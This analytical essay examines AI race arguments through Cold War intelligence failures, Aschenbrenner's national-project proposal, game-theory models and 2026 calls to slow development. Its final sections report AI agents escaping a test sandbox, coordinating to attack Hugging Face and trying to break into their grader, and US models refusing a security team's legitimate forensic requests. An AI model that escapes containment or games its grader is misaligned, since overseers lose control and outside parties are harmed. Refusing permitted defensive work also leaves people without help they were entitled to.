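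There were signs of this at the time. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 25. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had found a single launch site outside the test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was looking in the wrong places. Refuting this would have required photographing almost every place a missile might be, and U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union before one was shot down in May 1960.

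Satellites revealed how few missile launchers the Soviet Union had. The first successful mission of the Corona programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his British and American contacts that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 every agency except the Air Force accepted that the Soviets had no more than 25 launchers.

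The error's effect on American procurement is harder to determine. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States began or accelerated funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy made the gap a campaign issue in 1960, but his administration settled the size of the missile force largely after the gap had closed. On 13 November 1961, two months after the corrected estimate, the president's military adviser, General Taylor, told him that the services thought the planned force too small and some of his own staff thought it too big. Taylor listed this first among the open questions (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, remembered the Air Force asking at first for several thousand Minuteman missiles and then for 2,000 (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with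 Roswell Gilpatric*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 more on Polaris submarines.

McNamara gave that count in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), along with the principle behind it, that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, he conceded in a speech that same month that the Soviets had only a small stock of ICBMs in 1961. He explained that the United States had built its force because the Soviets had the technology and industry to make many more, and Washington could not be sure of their intentions. The false estimate got the programmes started and won them political support, but it did not by itself determine the size of the American force. Once it was disproved, the programmes' defenders argued from what the Soviets might do later.

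The Soviets did build more missiles later, as Penkovsky had warned they would, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. The missile gap could therefore be called premature rather than false. But timing matters in deciding whether to start a crash programme. If the rival is ten years from a large force rather than two, a country has time to watch it, to negotiate, or to wait for a better missile, as Khrushchev did.

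### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and over the next few years it destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty against such weapons. The Soviet Union at first resisted but agreed in 1971, and it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States and others in April 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons.

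Soviet leaders were planning to break the treaty while their diplomats were still negotiating it, though people often describe the cheating as coming after the signing. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a summary by Leitenberg, who co-wrote an 890-page history, dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, months before the signing.

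The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

A biological weapons programme was easier to hide than missiles. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a plant kept on standby for wartime production has no stockpile for anyone to find. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, oversaw much of the new work. According to the research centre CISSM, it ran a secret programme code-named Ferment, which used genetic engineering to make new strains of pathogens. Soviet officials lied to foreigners for decades, and the military lied to its own Politburo.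 In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

The treaty gave countries no way to check whether others were complying. The British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets removed both when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had less reason to insist on inspections because it had already renounced biological weapons and thought they had little military use compared with nuclear ones. A ban on research would also have caused difficulties for any country that studied dangerous microbes to make vaccines. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

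The truth about the programme came out in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described it. Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts.

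The United States had given the Soviets some reason to fear an American programme. After the announcement of November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The operation ended in mid-1971, before the treaty. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, thought the false stories might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since a government might decide to cheat for its own reasons and then make more anthrax because of a false report. Fear of a rival programme cannot explain why the Soviet one began, because it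 dated from 1928, when no other country had one.

American openness gave the secret Soviet program some help. After the Second World War the American scientist Theodor Rosebury published two books that stressed spreading germs through the air, and Leitenberg counts them among the sources that helped Soviet scientists. He also criticizes the Pentagon for carelessly publishing technical details of biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, which the Soviets apparently copied.

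This is good evidence for the race argument's view of rivals. The United States publicly and genuinely stopped its program, and its rival sped up. Negotiators should not assume that restraint will bring restraint in return. But it is poor evidence that the United States should have raced. Soviet bombers carrying biological weapons could not reach the American mainland apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China, and the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Keeping its own biological arsenal would have added little. The United States had room to be wrong about the Soviets because a lead in biological weapons did not let any country dominate the world. If the race argument's second premise is true of AGI, a country that trusted a rival that cheated would not have that margin for error, and it would need to discover the cheating much sooner.

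### How long the truth took

The Allies had a sound British assessment about a year and a half after Germany turned away from a bomb, and Alsos had confirmed it within two and a half years. Correcting the 1957 missile estimate took nearly four years. The Soviet biological expansion went on for almost eighteen years before a defector described it. Three episodes are too few to show how often governments misjudge their rivals, but it is fairly plain why the delays differed so much, since they depended less on how hard the rival tried to keep the secret than on whether the weapon needed anything large.

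A bomb programme in the 1940s needed huge plants to separate uranium or make plutonium. The Allies could check whether Germany had one by looking for construction, power supplies and radioactivity in rivers, and by tracking the few physicists able to lead the work. A missile force needed railways, launch pads and many thousands of workers, so satellites that covered the whole Soviet Union could show that it didn't have one. Partial coverage couldn't convince people who were determined to believe that the missiles were in areas not yet photographed.

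Satellites would not have exposed Biopreparat, because its buildings looked like laboratories and drug factories, which is what many of them were said to be. Exposing it would have taken inspectors with the right to choose their own sites, arrive at short notice, take samples and question staff. After 1992, American and European programmes paid to convert the civilian plants, which gave Western visitors access and assurance that the work there was legitimate. But Russia never opened the three main military laboratories, and in 2014 Leitenberg still could not say whether they were working on weapons. Claims that China is racing to AGI, and proposals for an agreement to slow down, raise the same question of what an outsider could see.

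Better evidence helps only if somebody is prepared to act on it. The Americans learned that Germany had no bomb and that the Soviets had hardly any missiles, but both times they carried on with the programme they had started out of fear. A government that says it is racing only because its rival is could state in advance what finding would make it slow down. Groves required every contrary possibility to be explained away first, a standard no intelligence service could have met before Germany was defeated.

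## The proposal for an American crash programme to build AGI

The best-known case for an American AGI project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner treats China much as General Groves treated Germany when he kept the Manhattan Project going because he could not rule out a German bomb. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent systems until the company fired him that April. According to a course page from Aalborg University, he had raised concerns about security at OpenAI and went on to found an AI investment fund managing over $1.5 billion. Five months after the essay came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a project much like the one he had predicted.

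### Aschenbrenner's case

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists, and that a state which used it for weapons research could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the advantage this would give with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If superintelligence produced ten years of military progress each year, a two-year lead in it would be roughly as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

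In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had built about as much new electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner thought it could steal whatever else it needed, and he disagreed with those who expected tacit knowledge to protect the American lead, arguing that Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs and that someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call.

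His plan to use part of a lead for safety work succeeds only if the lead is long. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check its systems, but a country two months ahead could not. He called the hope of a safety treaty fanciful. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating on a treaty. He preferred that the United States first make it obvious that it would win, and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

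In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, in a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He gives three main reasons for not leaving the work to private companies. They cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Their chief executives should not personally command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. And because they compete with one another, any company that used its lead to work on safety would risk being overtaken unless the others agreed to do the same.

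Aschenbrenner presents most of this as a forecast, with the project under way between late 2026 and 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and that commercial deals and looser export controls conflict with the security response he expected.

### The commission's version

The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the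 sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is already close to superintelligence.

In an interview with Axios in February 2025, the commissioner Michael Kuiken addressed the concern that people could lose control of AGI. He acknowledged risks along the way and said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". His preference about who should have AGI doesn't show that whoever has it will be able to control it.

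Kuiken also told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. That assumption is a sensible reason to prepare, but as a reason to race it has the same fault as Groves's standard, because no finding about China could count against it. The Obsolete Newsletter complained on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

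### What a decisive advantage would require

Both proposals depend on the claim that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require a sudden jump in military capability, because if it rose gradually, other states would build their own systems and stay roughly level. The new capability would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. They doubt that AGI short of superintelligence would meet these conditions, since the country that spread it fastest through its economy might gain the most, even if another country built it first.

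At Aschenbrenner's own figure of ten years of progress per calendar year, a two-month lead is worth about twenty months of technology, which would not have been enough to defeat Iraq in 100 hours. For two months to be worth twenty years, research would have to run at 120 times its normal speed. Armies would also have to procure, build and deploy whatever the research produced, which Rendall and colleagues report as a common sceptical argument. Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories would speed up production, and that superhuman hacking could disable a military with older technology without any factories.

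Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To disarm a country that has them, an attacker would have to destroy nearly every warhead, because most governments would not risk losing even one large city. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and an attack has an independent 98 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per warhead, it is almost 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and cheap interceptors to stop whatever is left. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and a state that found a good new way to track submarines would keep it secret.

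It is easier to observe whether leads last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that an advantage which disappears in months is not worth permanent sacrifices of safety. Some of that narrowing may come from the tests, because two models that both score near the maximum will have similar scores even if their abilities differ. A believer in recursive self-improvement can also argue that the gap will start to widen only when AI systems do most of the research. But if AI takes over more of the research at the leading laboratories and their followers still keep pace, the case for a decisive advantage gets weaker.

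### War, loss of control and power at home

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and know what it could do. They argue that a rival with the same beliefs would expect an American project to deprive it of its nuclear deterrent, and therefore of its independence. The rival would then have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, in the hope that the war stayed limited.

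They find only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of this. The rival might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it has no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might think it could still win, which is true only if the race is close. This last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead of about two years to leave time for safety. A lead that large would make a well-informed rival desperate, and shrinking it enough to keep the rival hopeful would leave no time to slow down.

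He acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike will be tremendous, and he offers non-interference to reduce them. But the offer is hard to believe, because a country that can disarm all its rivals can break its promises to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when, as here, the leader cannot credibly commit not to use its advantage. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but give its defenders a better answer. They think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, and that two nuclear powers would hesitate to fight over what looks like harmless activity. But they also warn that leaders might change their minds if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and that the two countries could fight anyway over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

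Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Control is also hardest, at least in theory, when a system's abilities jump suddenly, and a decisive advantage requires such a jump. A more convincing military case for racing therefore implies a greater danger from the system itself.

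War and loss of control are two of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others are that someone uses a controllable AGI to seize power, that rapid disruption makes one social system after another fail, and that people gradually hand over so much to AI that they can no longer take it back. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives a reader little reason to reject the others. Small increases across all five add up. If the risks were independent and each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 per cent. If racing doubled each to 4 per cent, it would be about 18 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no such figures, and nobody has reliable estimates.

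The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that whoever controlled an American superintelligence could dominate other Americans as well as foreigners, and a project that has to be quick and secret gets little public scrutiny. Aschenbrenner answers that leaving this power with chief executives would be worse, because the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. He is probably right that a company's board is a weaker check than the constitution. But when he describes what a dictator could do with superintelligence, he writes that robotic police and soldiers would obey perfectly, which removes the risk of a coup. Perfectly obedient American robots would not refuse illegal orders either, so his project's success would remove one of the checks he relies on.

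Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the American government would use its lead to set up a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has announced its aim of global AI dominance, cares much whether superintelligence would be aligned. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related criticism that he never adequately considered a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

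Defenders can fairly reply that the critics' position depends on cooperation working, and that Aschenbrenner's point about cheating is still a good one. Katzke and Futerman believe that inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. That is harder to believe in 2026 than it was in 2024, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to ordinary customers and train and run them in the same kinds of data centre.

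### Threatening sabotage

A different way to prevent a bid for dominance is to threaten to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, if one state makes an aggressive attempt at superintelligence, its rivals sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying. The three do believe that a state that alone had superintelligence would be dominant, and Amadori and colleagues quote them comparing it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

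Their proposal would use the threat of preventive attack, which Katzke and Futerman cite as a reason not to race, to stop the race. For it to work, each state has to notice the other's attempt in time, be able to do lasting damage, and convince the other that it would attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine nuclear powers bombing each other's data centres over research. Nuclear deterrence also has an obvious threshold, the use of a nuclear weapon, whereas an AI project gets more capable week by week and officials would have to decide how long they could safely wait before acting.

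Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the goal of better security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the premise that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and like Aschenbrenner's essay it treats security as a main reason for government involvement. If a national project kept Chinese agents out, China would lose its covert means of sabotage and have only missile strikes left. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore probably most stable when both sides' security is mediocre, though few people would recommend mediocre security as a policy.

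### Removing rules to go faster

A government can also try to win the race by regulating AI companies less. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He says this belief rests on three assumptions: that a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows companies down considerably, and that giving up oversight makes the country safer overall. He disputes the third, arguing that unregulated models would help foreign propagandists soon and makers of biological weapons later, wherever the models were built.

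His evidence on how much rules slow companies down is mostly indirect. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental law, and one review of it found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. Software companies may be different. Still, a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, one of the measures he wants to keep, would hardly delay new AI models. The argument does not apply to measures intended to slow companies down. A mandatory six-month pause to test a system, for example, has to be justified by the value of the tests.

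Abiri's criticism applies to politicians who want less regulation and to companies that cite China when lobbying against it. It applies much less to Aschenbrenner, who also says that America must win but wants nearly the opposite policy, with the government taking charge of AI.

### Is China racing?

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that people often tell him America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not. He adds that they tend to begin by saying they are not China experts.

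The best-known dissenter is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance. He writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and support his view by observing that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear work, and that Chinese officials do not talk in public as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit if Washington is afraid, much as the Air Force benefited from the missile gap. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of limits on the industry and partly because of Beijing's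 priorities.

Other evidence goes against him, and there is more of it than in 2024. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The same writer's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The number of companies matters too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China.

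The Chinese state also spends money on AI. A joint congressional report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November found that Beijing backs the spread of Chinese open-weight models with policy and capital, as a strategy to make other countries dependent on them. Its foreword compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. This is evidence of a contest for customers and influence, but weak evidence of a race to a decisive advantage. It may even count against such a race, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their best models away. A country that is behind might still publish them to win users while it catches up.

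The clearest sign that Chinese leaders are thinking about superintelligence is a mid-November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. It warned that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. The article is compatible with China wanting either a race or an agreement, since a government needs to take superintelligence seriously to want either.

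American officials find it hard to learn more. Kuiken led a commission delegation to China in July 2026, its first visit in seven years, and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*) quotes the analyst Denis Simon as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

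This evidence makes it implausible that China's companies have no interest in AGI. It does not show that the Chinese government has made reaching superintelligence first a national goal, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim was mainly about whether it has. An American crash programme could still prompt the government to adopt that goal.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How much the other side's intentions matter depends on what kind of game the two countries are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman argue that the situation is a trust dilemma, more often called an assurance game. The table gives one country's payoffs in each game. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and only their ranking matters to the argument. The numbers for the assurance game are illustrative.

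| Own choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: slow | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: slow | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed. Learning that the rival has slowed gives a side no reason to slow too, because racing then has an even higher payoff. An agreement to slow has to include penalties large enough to make racing the worse choice.

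In the assurance game, each side prefers to slow if the other slows, and races only because it fears the other will race. Each side will therefore slow if it trusts the other enough. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, the expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Inspections could raise *p* above that level, even with no penalty for cheating. But if the rival can hide a project as easily as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons, *p* stays low and both countries will race even though each would prefer that both slow.

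The tables differ only in whether a country does better by racing while its rival holds back than by slowing down too, so which game applies depends on whether winning would be good for the winner. Aschenbrenner would say that racing is better, since the country would get a long lead and could use some of it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman say that it is not, because a country racing alone still has to avoid a war, keep control of its system and remain a democracy.

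### A model of corner-cutting

Both tables leave out how carefully each side works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

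A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

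If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. If each team knows only its own capability, the strongest team wins, and it takes risks only if it is fairly weak. If everyone knows everything, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With a gap of Δ over the runner-up, it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. Putting *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

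| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams increase the risk here, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Less enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

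In the model, knowing about rivals' progress can increase the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. Governments should still watch each other, because they may discover that a rival is not racing, as the Allies did with Germany. The model excludes that possibility by assuming that every team is racing. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement.

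The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the American laboratories, because a merger reduces the number of teams. But when nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 therefore run the same risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. A merger that replaces commercial rivalry with military rivalry could leave the risk unchanged.

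The model does not cover enmity above 1, at which one side would prefer a disaster to the other's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might come to think this way, as some did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the main considerations fit together. Suppose that if both countries race, there is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance that the rival ends up in the lead. If one country slows alone, the risk of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent but the rival's chance of leading rises to 40 per cent. Catastrophe has a value of 0, one's own lead a value of 1 and the rival's lead a value of *v*, which equals 1 − *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

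Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), since the country has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of leading. Slowing alone is worth 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*). If both slow and the rival's chance of leading stays at 20 per cent, the value is 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*).

| Choice | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
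| Slow alone | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Both slow | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.95 |

Racing beats slowing alone only if *v*, the value of a world led by the rival, is below 0.75 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a world led by one's own country is 1. Anyone who puts *v* at 0.75 or higher should slow even if the rival does not. People who think a world led by the rival would mean permanent totalitarian rule will put *v* much lower and race.

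This slightly overstates the value of slowing alone, because it assumes that the rival becomes safer too. Carlsmith's doubt about dropping out of the race is that the others will go on producing the risk. If a rival that takes the lead does still run a 10 per cent risk, slowing alone is worth 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4*v*, and racing is better for any *v* below about 0.83. Slowing together is better than racing together for every *v* from 0 to 1, so even someone who sees the rival's victory as no better than catastrophe should prefer an agreement that both sides keep.

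Whether both sides would keep an agreement to slow down depends on what a country gains by racing while the other holds back. Suppose that racing alone cuts the rival's chance of leading to 5 per cent and carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05*v*), which is more than slowing together if *v* is below about 0.66. Below that figure the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.66 and 0.75 they are in an assurance game, and above 0.75 each should slow whatever the other does. With these numbers, which game they are in depends on how much the two governments dread each other.

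Nobody knows any of the inputs. If racing carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and slowing alone 15 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, racing is better only when *v* is below 0.25. With risks of 3 and 1.5 per cent, it is better up to about 0.93. How much slowing helps the rival matters just as much. If slowing raises the rival's chance of leading from 20 per cent to only 25 per cent, rather than 40, the original threshold of 0.75 falls to 0.13. This effect is probably the easiest input to estimate, because it depends partly on measurable things such as how far behind the rival is and how much of its progress comes from copying. The value of *v* is partly a moral judgement, so intelligence about China cannot settle it.

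## The call of September 2026 to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. They wrote that their companies might soon automate AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then need to buy time, they argued, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown.

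The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, so someone who wanted America to develop AI as fast as possible for another year could also have signed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his name that the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A public list of people who acknowledge this gives the companies some reason to trust one another. That trust would help in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

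### Amodei's two reasons

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He distinguished this "pacing" from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

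His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later found evidence of this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

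The second reason was a break-in in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped a supposedly sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Axios reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause training its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

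Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own tests and found three cases where its model Claude had hacked into a real company. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, explains that Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude treated the companies it found as part of the exercise. That looks more like a factual mistake than the behaviour Amodei describes in OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program that graded them. But two of the three companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

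Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way. The timeline for an attack on that scale is his forecast, and he runs one of the few companies with access to the models that would inform it.

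The break-in also showed how caution at American companies can help Chinese ones. According to Cain, Hugging Face's security team asked the most advanced American models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because the requests looked like hacking. The team used a downloaded Chinese model instead.

### Why he had rejected a pause

Amodei had opposed slowing down twice before, for different reasons. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers want to fix. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of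 something going seriously wrong.

The bacteria comparison applies to laboratory research but not to the other work a pause might have allowed. The July signatories complained that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down deliberately. Governments could have started building those tools in 2023, when the models were weak.

His other objection, from his January 2026 essay, was that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI if companies in democracies held back. He still holds this objection, and it explains most of the limits in his plan.

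### Three steps, and who is bound by them

In the first step, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify it.

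Only the first step bound anyone in September, and it bound only Anthropic, which had promised to let evaluators in. That promise did not require the company to slow development.

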